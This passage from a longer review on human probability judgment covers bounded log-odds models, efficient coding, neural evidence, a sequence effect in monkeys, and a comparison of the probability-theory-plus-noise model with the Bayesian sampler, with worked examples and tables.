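Here V(p) measures the uncertainty and κ sets how strongly a person allows for it. For lotteries, V(p) is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. For dots, Zhang and colleagues suppose that people take in only a sample of n dots out of the N on the screen, so they use the textbook variance of a sample proportion:

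$$V(p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

This is zero if the person takes in every dot. The last step adds normal noise ε and converts the result back into a probability:

$$\pi(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Lambda_\omega(p)+\varepsilon)}}$$

(For lotteries, the model adds the noise to the price that the person puts on the gamble instead.)

The table shows how these steps change four probabilities, leaving out the noise. The illustrative settings are bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, Ψ = 3, κ = 5, an anchor of 0 and V(p) = p(1 − p).

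| True probability | Log-odds | After the cut-off | On the internal scale | Weight ω | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The judgment never reaches 1, so if a person treats a stated certainty as certain but puts every lower probability through these steps, their judgments will jump between "almost certain" and "certain". Kahneman and Tversky drew such jumps at both ends of the weighting function in their original paper on prospect theory, but most later formulas leave them out.

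Unlike the simple log-odds observer, this model can also produce judgments that are too extreme. If the bounds narrow to −1 and 1 while Ψ stays at 3, the internal scale magnifies small departures from even odds, and a true probability of 0.70 is judged to be 0.78. About a tenth of the people Zhang and colleagues tested showed this reversed pattern.

### Choosing the range

The 75 people in the new experiment judged the share of dots of one colour and priced lotteries, with the same eleven probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 in both tasks. The bounded model fitted their answers better than eleven variants of it. The estimated bounds were surprisingly narrow, about 0.16 to 0.80 for dots and 0.35 to 0.85 for lotteries, so more than half of the probabilities in each task fell outside them.

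Zhang and colleagues argue that these narrow ranges make good use of a limited memory. They measured this by mutual information, the average amount by which a response reduces uncertainty about the true probability. They simulated a person with the median settings, varied only the two bounds, and calculated the mutual information for each pair. The bounds people used gave mutual information within 1.31% of the maximum for dots and 2.83% for lotteries. Covering the whole range from 0.01 to 0.99 would have fallen short of the maximum by 16.7% and 12.3%, respectively.

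For individuals the shortfall averaged about 10%, so the median person looks more efficient than most real people. The lottery result also suggests that many different bounds would score well. People's bounds for lotteries were lopsided, with more room for high probabilities, and the basic calculation gives such bounds no advantage. Zhang and colleagues could explain them only by also assuming that larger values come with more noise, but the lopsided bounds were within 3% of the maximum even without that assumption.

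Comparing experiments gives better evidence that people adjust the range. If people narrow their bounds when an experiment uses a narrow range of probabilities, the slope of the distortion should be steeper in that experiment. Across twelve earlier studies of gambles, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between the slope and the spread of the probabilities in log-odds. The studies also differed in other ways, including the formula each used to estimate the slope, so an experiment that varied only the spread would be more convincing.

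Estimates can carry information and still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who estimates dangers of 0.9 and 0.95 as 0.01 and 0.2. This person distinguishes the two dangers very well, but with disastrous results. In the model, accuracy depends on the anchor and on κ. Their median values gave errors about 6% above the minimum in the dot task and 8% above it in the lottery task. Zhang and colleagues caution that people need not calculate any optimum to get this close. A simple habit could explain why the anchor was near log-odds of 0, or even odds, in both tasks.

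### How far the model is Bayesian

The model's use of an anchor resembles Bayesian shrinkage. The Bayesian weight τ²/(τ² + σ²) equals 1/(1 + σ²/τ²), which has the same form as 1/(1 + κV). If V were the noise variance σ², κ would be 1/τ², where τ² is the prior variance, and the anchor would be the prior mean. Tong and colleagues prove that, without the cut-off and with little noise, the model's bias nearly matches that of a Bayesian observer with a single-peaked prior.

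The model differs from a Bayesian observer in how the weight on the signal varies. An observer with constant noise in log-odds and a normal prior would give every signal the same weight. An observer whose uncertainty came from sampling dots would give less weight to extreme signals, because the variance of a sample proportion on the log-odds scale is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)). With ten sampled dots, this is 0.4 at p = 0.5 and 1.1 at p = 0.9. Such an observer should therefore shrink extreme values more, whereas the model shrinks them less because it measures uncertainty on the probability scale and then averages on the log-odds scale. Zhang and colleagues instead defend the formula by showing that it can come close to minimizing the error in the final probability.

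A Bayesian observer must also work from its signal alone, but the weight in this model depends on the true p. In the table, 0.90 and 0.95 have the same value on the internal scale, so an observer with only that value could not tell them apart, yet the model's judgments differ because ω differs. Zhang and colleagues say the formula for ω stands in for a person's own rough estimate of the uncertainty, but it still restores information that the cut-off had removed. They calculate mutual information from responses simulated with the whole model, so some of the apparent efficiency of narrow bounds may come from this restored information.

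The cut-off and the choice of range are assumptions about encoding, and a Bayesian model could include them too. Tong and colleagues object that the cut-off makes precision change abruptly at the bounds. When they estimate the encoding from people's answers without assuming a formula, the estimated precision varies smoothly and stays finite at 0 and 1. They also object to the single anchor, because it cannot represent an expectation that probabilities will cluster around two different values.

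### A brain response to uncertainty

If people allow for uncertainty in this way, their brains should register something like p(1 − p) even when nobody asks about it. Ren and colleagues looked for this response with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. In their dot-tracking experiment, 22 people watched each sequence of orange and blue displays for about six seconds and then reported the share of one colour in the last display. Some sequences stopped early, so participants had to keep track throughout.

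In half of the sequences, the share of the target colour, p, alternated between values below and above 0.5 at 3.33 cycles per second, while p(1 − p) varied irregularly. In the other half, p alternated between values near 0.5 and values far from it, so p(1 − p) had the regular rhythm instead. Brain activity followed the rhythm in both cases, although the task never required participants to attend to p(1 − p).

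Ren and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each quantity from brain signals at different delays after a display appeared. With displays of 100 to 900 dots, they reconstructed p best after about 327 milliseconds and p(1 − p) best after about 419 milliseconds. An estimate of uncertainty available this early could plausibly influence the judgment.

Ren and colleagues found the link with distortion by comparing these displays with smaller ones of 10 to 90 dots. The log-odds slope was about 26% higher for the large displays. The slope rose most in the people whose brain responses shifted most from p(1 − p) toward p, with a correlation of 0.67 at one sensor toward the front and top of the head. The bounded model predicts this direction, but the result comes from only 22 people and one of 102 sensors, although they corrected for the number of sensors. They also acknowledge that a correlation cannot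 show that the brain response causes the distortion.

It is also unclear whether the response reflects uncertainty. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how evenly the two colours are mixed, and a mixed display looks different from one that is nearly all orange. Ren and colleagues kept overall brightness constant and found that removing the influence of eight other features, including colour variance, had little effect on the timing. But the colour measures among those features varied mostly with the number of dots, so they may not have captured how evenly the colours were mixed.

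## Efficient coding and estimates that are too extreme

The log-odds observer encodes probabilities the same way regardless of which ones it has learned to expect. Its signals are most precise near 0 and 1, even if every probability it encounters is 0.5. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that people have limited encoding precision and devote it to the values they expect to encounter most often. The idea began in research on the senses. In 1981, for example, Simon Laughlin reported that certain cells in a fly's eye respond most steeply to the contrast levels most common in the fly's surroundings.

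The prior therefore shapes a Bayesian observer's encoding as well as its decoding, where it favours some candidate values over others. These two effects can push an estimate in opposite directions, which gives Bayesian theories a way to explain judgments that are too extreme.

### How an estimate can move away from the prior's peak

In 2015 Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker used efficient coding to explain why people tend to see a slightly tilted line as farther from vertical than it is. A Bayesian observer with an ordinary code should make the opposite error, because vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in our surroundings.

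An example with probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose someone expects probabilities near 0.5, with a prior that rises linearly from zero at p = 0 to a peak at p = 0.5, then falls linearly to zero at p = 1. Under an efficient code, F(p) is the share of the prior that lies below p, so it is steepest at the peak. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding precision is 20 at p = 0.5, 12 at p = 0.7 and 4 at p = 0.9.

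A true probability of 0.7 produces an average signal of 0.82, because 82% of the prior lies below 0.7. An observer who receives a signal of 0.82 could also be seeing a true probability of 0.63 if noise raised the signal by one standard deviation, or 0.80 if noise lowered it by the same amount. The likelihood therefore has a longer tail on the upper side, where the code is coarser.

The prior favours values near 0.5 and pulls the estimate back, but not far enough to cancel the tail. Equal steps along the signal scale contain equal amounts of the prior, so the observer thinks the truth is as likely to lie between 0.63 and 0.70 as between 0.70 and 0.80. The upper range is wider, and the posterior mean therefore lies above 0.70. Noise in the signal adds a further push, since a signal that is too high by 0.1 shifts the estimate more than one that is too low by 0.1. (The limit at 1 trims the upper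 tail and weakens both effects.)

These results depend on the code being more precise where the prior is higher. If precision were the same everywhere, only the pull toward 0.5 would remain, as in the first worked example.

### From expectations to a weighting function

Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, apply efficient coding to the stated probabilities in lotteries. In their model, a person encodes p with n simple units, each of which is either on or off. The signal is the number of units that are on. Each unit switches on with probability θ(p), and the person's code is the θ that maximizes the mutual information between p and the signal:

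$$\theta(p) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,C(p)\right)$$

Here C(p) is the share of the prior below p. Encoding precision is then π√n times the prior density at p. With ten units and a flat prior, the precision is about 10 everywhere, the same as in the first worked example.

Frydman and Jin's main illustration is a U-shaped prior, which is 27 times as high at 0 and 1 as at 0.5. The chance that a given unit switches on rises from 1.3% to 4.6% when p rises from 2% to 4%, but only from 49.8% to 50.2% when p rises from 49% to 51%, so the observer can hardly tell 49% from 51%.

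The observer then decodes the signal by Bayes' rule and reports the posterior mean. The table gives the average reports with ten units and three different priors. In the last column, half of the prior covers the whole scale evenly and the other half lies between 0.38 and 0.62. (Each column is symmetrical around 0.5.)

| True probability | U-shaped prior | Flat prior | Prior heaped in the middle |
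|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The U-shaped prior gives the inverse-S pattern. The observer overestimates small probabilities, even though it encodes them so precisely, because different probabilities can leave all ten units off. This happens 96% of the time when the true probability is 1%, but also about half the time when it is 5% and 4% of the time when it is 15%. When every unit is off, the observer has to allow for these larger values, so it reports about 3.5%.

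A prior concentrated near the middle makes this observer's estimates too extreme over only part of the scale. Estimates of probabilities between about 0.3 and 0.5 move away from 0.5, so that 0.4 becomes 0.36. Below about 0.3, the observer has so little precision that the limit at 0 has the larger effect and moves estimates toward 0.5.

The explanation of the inverse-S pattern requires people to have a U-shaped prior. Frydman and Jin cite earlier findings that most English phrases for probability describe extreme probabilities, and that people report encountering extreme probabilities more often than intermediate ones. Their own finding that people compare fractions more accurately near 0 and 1 is also consistent with such a prior. When the two fractions differed by two percentage points, the 800 participants were right 72.3% of the time for fractions between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range,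 they were right 2.6 percentage points more often and answered about a tenth of a second faster. The advantage persisted when both numerators had two digits, so the ease of reading small numbers does not fully explain it. But the advantage is small, and a fixed log-odds code also fits it.

### Changing what people expect

A better test is to change people's expectations and see whether their weighting function changes. Frydman and Jin did this in two preregistered online experiments. Participants used a slider to price lotteries that paid $25 with a stated probability and otherwise nothing, under a payment rule that rewards honest prices. The first lotteries, 24 in one experiment and 30 in the other, were meant to set expectations, and six test lotteries followed.

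One group, for instance, saw test probabilities between 0.38 and 0.62. Half of its members had just priced lotteries with middling probabilities, and the other half lotteries with extreme ones. Efficient coding implies that the first half would respond more strongly to differences among the test probabilities. Two other groups saw low or high test probabilities, after pricing lotteries whose probabilities were either similar to those in the test or middling.

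The table shows how much a price, as a fraction of $25, rose per unit of stated probability. A slope of 1 would mean full sensitivity to probability.

| Test probabilities | Earlier lotteries | Slope, 600 recruited | Slope, 750 recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 to 0.31 | Low | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.11 to 0.31 | Middling | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | Extreme | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | Middling | 1.03 | 1.21 |
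| 0.69 to 0.89 | High | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.69 to 0.89 | Middling | 0.82 | 0.86 |

In all six comparisons, people were more sensitive to probabilities like those they had recently seen. In the larger experiment, one extra percentage point in the middle of the scale added $0.30 to the price after lotteries with middling probabilities, but only $0.18 after lotteries with extreme ones. The difference for high probabilities was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second (p = 0.16).

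In the larger experiment, Frydman and Jin excluded 83 people whose prices fell as the chance of winning rose, and another 135 who did not slow down when a final lottery had a surprising probability. That left 532 participants. The second rule could bias the sample towards people whose expectations had changed the most, but they report that the results hold without it.

This supports efficient coding over other Bayesian models, which predict the opposite. If the code is fixed in log-odds, a prior concentrated in the middle only adds shrinkage there, which flattens the curve. Frydman and Jin show that the model in Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* also predicts a flatter curve. Frydman and Jin's own model, with ten units and half of the prior set by recent experience, gives slopes of about 0.75 and 1.5 for the middle range, compared with 0.71 and 1.21 in the data.

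Decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge a probability by comparing it with others they remember, could also explain the result, because it too predicts greater sensitivity where recent examples are dense. Frydman and Jin treat the theory as complementary to efficient coding, since people may achieve an efficient code through a memory process of this kind. A less interesting possibility is that people learn to spread their prices over the part of the slider they use most.

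The experiments are also less informative about the curve's level than about its slope. After middling lotteries, people priced a 62% chance as though it were 46%, whereas the model predicts about 69%. Allowing for ordinary risk aversion narrows this gap, but the data don't show estimates moving away from 0.5 on both sides. They also don't show people overweighting small probabilities, unless one assumes substantial risk aversion.

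The second experiment also asked participants how likely the next lottery's probability was to fall in each tenth of the scale. After fifteen lotteries, their answers resembled the probabilities they had just seen. People who put more weight on the range they were about to face were more sensitive within it. This link was clear for low probabilities but weaker for the other two ranges, where it was significant only at the 10% level.

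Before the first lottery, however, the average participant expected middling probabilities, and 23% gave a flat prior, whereas the model requires a U-shaped one. If people's codes followed these initial expectations, their weighting functions should be steepest in the middle, the reverse of the usual finding. The question may have measured what people expect from an experiment rather than what they have met over a lifetime. Still, Frydman and Jin's 2025 revision replaces the U-shaped lifetime prior with a flat one. Efficient coding correctly predicted how the weighting function would change, but its explanation of the function's usual shape depends on a prior that nobody has measured convincingly.

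### Whether the distortion could be useful

Which code is most efficient depends on its purpose. Frydman and Jin found that if people chose the code that earned them the most money in the experiment rather than the most informative code, the two sets of earlier lotteries would produce similar weighting functions. They conclude that their participants were probably maximizing information.

Keno Juechems and colleagues proposed in 2021 that if decisions are unavoidably noisy, people earn more by distorting values and probabilities roughly as they do than by representing them accurately. In two experiments, the researchers changed the conditions that determine which distortion is best, and participants' distortions changed to match.

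Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, people know the probabilities exactly but have only noisy impressions of the rewards. They must decide how often to think about each possible outcome, and the best policy is to think about unlikely outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant.

This is because careful perception only helps when a lottery and its safe alternative are nearly equal in value. An extreme reward attached to a likely outcome usually makes the choice obvious, so in close decisions, extreme rewards are disproportionately attached to unlikely outcomes. An efficient code represents extreme rewards less precisely because they are rare, so people need extra impressions of unlikely outcomes to compensate for the lost precision. The proof assumes that rewards cluster symmetrically around a typical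 value.

Thinking more often about an outcome distorts a choice only if people lump outcomes together and average all their impressions, so that whatever they think about most counts most. If they keep their impressions of each outcome separate, they can still weight them by the true probabilities. Netzer and colleagues suggest that people inherited the sampling habit from simpler surroundings, where lumping did no harm. This is an argument about why a weighting function might have evolved, and it doesn't rely on a noisy signal of probability.

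### People who exaggerate

Frydman and Jin's participants became more or less sensitive depending on what they had seen. In Khaw and colleagues' ring experiment, the eleven participants differed from one another even though all were told that every proportion of green rings from 0 to 1 was equally likely in each new box. The correct prior was therefore flat, and an efficient code for it would be equally precise for all proportions.

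Khaw and colleagues fitted their log-odds line to each person's reports separately, using the ideal observer's forecasts as the benchmark. The slope γ ranged from 0.41 to 1.82. Five people's estimates were reliably conservative, five people's were reliably too extreme, and one person's were indistinguishable from unbiased.

These estimates use only the moments when people moved the slider, which they did after fewer than one draw in eleven. While someone waits, the ideal forecast changes but their report does not, so they look more conservative than they are. A single slope fitted to everyone is 0.985 over all draws but 1.155 at the moments of adjustment. The slope over all draws is therefore close to 1 partly because people wait and partly because opposite biases cancel. When each person has a separate slope, the average at the moments of adjustment is 1.03.

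Each person's bias was fairly stable across ten sessions of 1,000 draws. Slopes in the earlier sessions correlated with slopes in the later ones at 0.59. People who exaggerated also tended to respond faster (a correlation of −0.64). The evidence for individual biases is strong, but Khaw and colleagues warn that the biases might not cancel out in another group of people.

They compared this line with three models of how people might arrive at their estimates. The first applies Bayes' rule but gives each new ring too much or too little weight. The second, the delta rule, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result. The third is Costello and Watts's counting model, applied to a run of recent rings. The line scored better on the Bayesian information criterion than the first two models for all eleven people, and better than the counting model for nine.

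The line does not show where a bias comes from, but the fitted counting model gives a clue. In that model, three of the five people who exaggerated counted between four and six rings. Four rings will often be all green or all red by chance, even when the box holds many of both colors. Khaw and colleagues suggest that overly extreme estimates may come from relying too heavily on recent observations, which would not involve a prior over probabilities.

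Unlike the simpler Bayesian models, efficient coding can accommodate the participants who exaggerated, by assuming they expected middling probabilities despite the instructions. But it did not predict which participants would exaggerate, and Khaw and colleagues did not measure expectations. They propose an experiment that could help, in which middling proportions really are more common. They think the exaggerators might then become conservative, as a fixed code would imply. Efficient coding instead implies that they would exaggerate as much as before, or more, in the middle of the scale.

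### A reversal in two monkeys

Netzer and colleagues cite studies of monkeys as evidence that overweighting small probabilities has deep evolutionary roots. In one of those studies, *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz, 2019), the same animals both overweighted and underweighted small probabilities. Two macaques repeatedly chose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble that paid half a millilitre or nothing. The width of a bar on a screen showed the probability of winning. Each animal had first learned what the bars meant over more than 10,000 trials.

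Some sessions presented gambles with different probabilities in random order. Others repeated the same gamble against various safe amounts before moving to the next. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues fitted a utility curve and a probability weighting function to each day's choices. Both monkeys showed the inverse-S pattern in the mixed sessions, but in the repeated sessions both underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones.

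After the main trials each day, one monkey also chose between pairs of gambles that had not been used to fit the curves. These gambles came in mixed order after both kinds of session. The monkey's preferences still differed between the two kinds of day, broadly as the fitted curves predicted (a correlation of 0.78), so the effect of repetition lasted beyond the repeated trials.

The change may have arisen because both monkeys were more likely to gamble if their previous gamble had paid off. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues simulated an animal that treats probabilities accurately but adds a fixed amount to the gamble's value after a win and subtracts the same amount after a loss. If the animal has just taken an 80% gamble and is offered it again, the last one was a win four times in five, so the adjustment is usually upward. With a repeated 20% gamble, it is usually downward. The animal therefore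 appears to overestimate the 80% probability and underestimate the 20% one. In a mixed sequence, the last result is unrelated to the current gamble's probability, so the effect disappears.

The simulation reproduced the difference between the two conditions. By this reasoning, however, the habit should shift all the gambles in a mixed sequence by about the same amount, so the inverse-S pattern found in mixed sequences seems to have another cause.

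Neither a fixed code nor an efficient one predicts the reversal. An observer that sees the same probability dozens of times should come to expect it, and a prior concentrated on the true value should produce little bias in either direction. The distortion should therefore have faded in the repeated sessions, but it changed sign. A Bayesian could reply that the animals were learning about the gambles from their results as well as reading the symbols, but that theory differs from those that attribute the distortion to noise in encoding a stated probability.

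### The same sum as an urn or a taxi

The wording of a problem can have a similar effect in people. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analyses answers that 48 people at the University of Konstanz gave in 1988 to twelve versions of one calculation. In some versions, they judged the colour of an urn from balls drawn from it. In others, they judged the colour of a taxi in a hit-and-run accident from what witnesses said. Each problem stated how common the colour was and how reliable the evidence was.

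On average, the colour in question had a base rate of 15%, and each ball or witness indicated the correct colour 77.5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives 0.38 after one piece of evidence and 0.88 after three that agree. With urns, people's average answers were between 0.38 and 0.44 after one ball, which is close to correct, but they were no higher after three balls, which is severe conservatism. With taxis, the averages were between 0.60 and 0.77 after one witness, because many people ignored the base rate and gave the witness's reliability as their answer. Three witnesses raised the averages to between 0.71 and 0.84. Stating the problems as frequencies instead of single probabilities did not help.

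Kopp attributes both errors to the base rate and the evidence competing for attention. Bayes' rule adds the log-odds of the base rate to the log-odds contributed by the evidence, giving each a weight of 1. In Kopp's model, the two weights must add up to 1, and the context determines how people divide that total. Problems about urns draw attention to the base rate, while problems about taxis and witnesses draw it to the evidence.

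Kopp built the model from these same answers, so it explains the pattern only after the fact. It also can't match the average answers after one ball and after three balls with the same weight on the base rate. A weight of about 0.54 reproduces the average answer after one ball but gives 0.68 after three balls, when people's average answer was 0.39. Matching that answer would require a weight of about 0.77. The division of attention would therefore have to change with the number of balls as well as with the story, and the model has no rule for how it changes.

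## Judgments built from small mental samples

People who look at dots or read about a lottery are shown the probability, but to judge how likely rain is on a random day in England, they must rely on memory or imagination. According to several theories, they do this by bringing a few instances to mind, such as particular rainy and dry days, and noting how many contain the event.

One reason to believe this is that judgments depend on how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many words in four pages of a novel fitted certain patterns. People gave higher estimates for seven-letter words ending in "ing" than for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every such "ing" word also has "n" in that place. Sampling would also explain why people give different answers when asked the same question twice, since they would call up new instances each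 time.

However, fair samples are right on average, so sampling alone does not explain conservatism. Some other process must alter the sample before the person answers.

### Misreading the sample or adjusting it

Costello and Watts call their counting model probability theory plus noise, or PT+N. They imagine that memory holds a flag for each past episode, recording whether event A happened. To judge the probability of A, a person draws N episodes at random, reads their flags and reports the share that seem to contain A. Each time, there is a chance d, below one half, that the person misreads the flag. If the true probability is p, an episode counts as A with probability

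$$(1-d)p + d(1-p) = (1-2d)p + d$$

The left-hand side adds the correct readings of A to the false ones.

In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher argue that the idea of reading flags can also cover events that have never happened, though it seems to leave them out. They say that remembering and imagining are similar processes, so a person can construct possible futures and count those, with the same risk of error.

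In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different explanation, the Bayesian sampler, in which people read their samples correctly but allow for the samples' small size. Suppose a visitor to a village fair remembers only one throw at a coconut, and that throw knocked the coconut down. The success rate in this sample is 100%, but it would be rash to expect every throw to succeed.

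The visitor can avoid this mistake by combining the sample with a prior, Beta(b, b), which treats the event and its absence alike. If S of the N instances contain the event, the answer is

$$\frac{S+b}{N+2b}$$

With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an answer of two thirds. Martins used the same formula for stated probabilities, but the sample there belonged to whoever stated the probability, while here it is in the judge's own mind.

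On average S is Np, so the average answer is

$$\frac{Np+b}{N+2b} = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,p + \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

If d = b/(N + 2b), then 1 − 2d = N/(N + 2b), and the sampler's line is identical to PT+N's. With ten samples and b = 1, the sampler's average answer for an event with a probability of 0.05 is 1.5/12, or 0.125. PT+N gives the same average if people misread one flag in twelve. Average answers also cannot separate N from b, because twenty samples with b = 2 produce the same line.

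The theories still differ on whether the bias is a fault. In PT+N, people would do better without it. In the Bayesian sampler, it improves accuracy when samples are small. If all probabilities are equally common and a person draws three samples, adjusting the count with b = 1 reduces the mean squared error from 0.056 to 0.033. Unadjusted counts need very large samples to be reliable. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of an estimate to within 0.02.

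### Sums that should come to zero

Nobody knows the probability that a person privately assigns to rain, which makes bias in such judgments hard to measure. Costello and Watts avoid this problem by combining several answers from the same person. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

$$P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)-P(A)=0$$

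Rules of this kind are called probability identities. They must hold whatever a person believes about the weather, provided that the beliefs are consistent.

If every answer averages (1 − 2d)P + d, the true probabilities in an identity still cancel, leaving +d for each added term and −d for each subtracted term. The upper identity has two of each, so it should hold on average. The lower one has two added terms and one subtracted term, so it should average d.

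Suppose A has a probability of 0.3, B has 0.4, both together have 0.1, and d is 0.1. The average answers are then 0.34 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.18 for both, and 0.58 for at least one, so the upper identity gives 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0. The average answer for A without B is 0.26, so the lower identity gives 0.18 + 0.26 − 0.34 = 0.10.

In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) tested sixteen identities on 60 students in Dublin, who judged the chances of weather such as "cold and rainy" on a random day in Ireland. PT+N predicted that eight of the identities would average zero, and their averages in two groups of students were between −0.08 and 0.02. It predicted that four others would average d, and they averaged 0.235. For the last four, which mix conjunctions with conditional probabilities, it predicted an average of about half of d, and they averaged 0.12.

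Individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the identities that averaged zero, so answers agreed with probability theory only on average. The model is simple, yet it predicted which identities would fail and by roughly how much. But the pattern shows only that something pulls answers toward 0.5, since even a person who answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy the upper identity and violate the lower one. The Bayesian sampler makes the same predictions as PT+N for all identities without conditional probabilities.

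The failures are a problem for the claim that the sampler is rational. A person with flat priors for "A and B" and "A and not B" cannot consistently have a flat prior for A, because the probability of A is the sum of the other two. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater point out that a consistent set of priors, called a Dirichlet prior, would be no harder to use. But it would make every identity average zero, and not all of them do. The three researchers suggest that people apply one generic prior to every question because it is often unclear whether a real event is simple or compound. The sampler therefore follows Bayes' rule on each question, but with priors that are inconsistent across questions.

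### When a conjunction seems likelier than its parts

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" to be more probable than B alone, although it can't be. Under either theory, answers to both questions vary, so the answer for the conjunction should sometimes be higher by chance if the true probabilities are close. But this should happen less than half the time, since the average answer for the conjunction would still be lower. In experiments, some conjunctions produce the fallacy in more than 85% of people and others in fewer than 10%.

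To account for the higher rates, Costello and Watts assume that people misread conjunctions and disjunctions more often than simple events, at a rate of d + Δd. They reason that errors about A and errors about B both affect a judgment about the two together. In the Bayesian sampler, people instead draw fewer samples for a conjunction because each sample takes more work to check.

If B has a probability of 0.05, ten samples with b = 1 give an average answer of 0.125, as before. If "A and B" has a probability of 0.04 and people draw only five samples for it, its average answer is 1.2/7, or about 0.17. This is higher than the average for B, so most people would now commit the fallacy. In PT+N, misreading rates of one in twelve for B and one in seven for the conjunction have the same effect.

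More generally, the conjunction gets the higher average answer when

$$\Delta d\,[1-2P(A\text{ and }B)] > (1-2d)\,[P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)]$$

The left-hand side is the extra pull toward 0.5, and the right-hand side is the true difference after the ordinary pull shrinks it. The conjunction fallacy should be most common when B is unlikely and A is likely, because the conjunction is then rare but nearly as probable as B. Experiments have found this pattern.

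PT+N can explain conjunction fallacy rates above one half only with Δd, so those rates are not independent support for it. Better support comes from a comparison with the quantum probability model, which uses mathematics from quantum physics. In that model, judgments can depend on the order in which people consider two events. When A causes B, people can rate the conjunction above B but not above A. Costello and colleagues found the fallacy equally often for causes and effects, as PT+N predicts.

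Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, use other experiments to dispute PT+N's explanation. In these experiments, people sometimes judge C to be more likely than B once they know that A is true, yet judge "A and B" to be more likely than "A and C". Pulling each answer toward 0.5 cannot by itself produce this reversal. Costello and Watts replied that PT+N can produce it with suitable noise rates, because its rule for conditional probabilities is more complicated than a pull toward 0.5. The basic Bayesian sampler cannot produce it.

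### Conditional probabilities

The rule for conditional probabilities is also where the two theories first make different predictions about averages. Consider the chance that a day is frosty, given that it is icy. In PT+N, a person finds the remembered days that seem icy and counts how many of those seem frosty. They can misread a day in either respect. With A for frosty and B for icy, Costello and Watts derive the average answer

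$$\frac{(1-2d)^2P(A\text{ and }B)+d(1-2d)[P(A)+P(B)]+d^2}{(1-2d)P(B)+d}$$

The estimated probability of frost on an icy day is the probability that a day seems both frosty and icy, divided by the probability that it seems icy. In the Bayesian sampler, the person instead thinks only of icy days, and so estimates the conditional probability like any other. The average answer is (1 − 2d)P(A|B) + d, where P(A|B) is the true probability of A given B (here, frost given ice).

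The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so that the true probability of frost given ice is 0.8. With d = 0.1, the sampler gives 0.74 and PT+N gives 0.43. PT+N's answer is low because ice is rare enough that half of the days that seem icy are ice-free days that were misread.

Since nobody knows what probabilities the participants have in mind, the test again uses identities. One of them says that the chance of frost is made up of frost on icy days and frost on other days:

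$$P(A|B)P(B)+P(A|\text{not }B)P(\text{not }B)-P(A)=0$$

In PT+N, multiplying by the judged probability of B removes the denominator, and the identity always averages zero. In the Bayesian sampler, it averages

$$d(1-2d)\,[P(A|B)+P(A|\text{not }B)-2P(A)]$$

This is about 0.05 for the ice and frost above, about −0.05 for two common events that nearly always go together, and zero for unrelated events.

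Zhu, Sanborn and Chater therefore asked 59 people about two pairs of closely linked descriptions, one rare ("icy" and "frosty") and one common ("normal" and "typical"). Participants answered each of 40 questions about the weather in England three times. The experimenters tested four identities of this kind for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts: positive for icy and frosty, negative for normal and typical.

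They also fitted the models to each person's average answers. The sampler fitted best for 40 people, PT+N for 18, and simple counting, with neither noise nor a prior, for one. A possible problem is that "normal" and "typical" are almost synonyms, so people might read "normal or typical" as one description followed by an explanation of it. When they left out the questions containing "or", the counts were 37, 20 and two.

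Another experiment, with 84 people, used the milder pairs "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". The identities were now close to zero, as PT+N predicts. But the sampler predicts values too small to detect for events this weakly linked, so the result favours neither theory. The sampler fitted 52 people best and PT+N the other 32.

The results were less clear when Zhu, Sanborn and Chater compared the models with people's individual answers instead of their averages. With at most 17 samples per judgment, the Bayesian sampler did better in both experiments. With larger samples, the models did about equally well in the first experiment, and PT+N fitted more people in the second. Rounding may partly explain this. People who round tend to repeat the same answer, which a model can reproduce only with a large sample, and a large sample removes the Bayesian sampler's bias but not PT+N's.

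The results for averages also concern how people handle the word "given" more than why their answers are conservative. PT+N's supporters could accept that people think only of icy days and still hold that they misread their samples. PT+N's predicted averages would then match the sampler's for every kind of question in these experiments.

### The scatter of repeated answers

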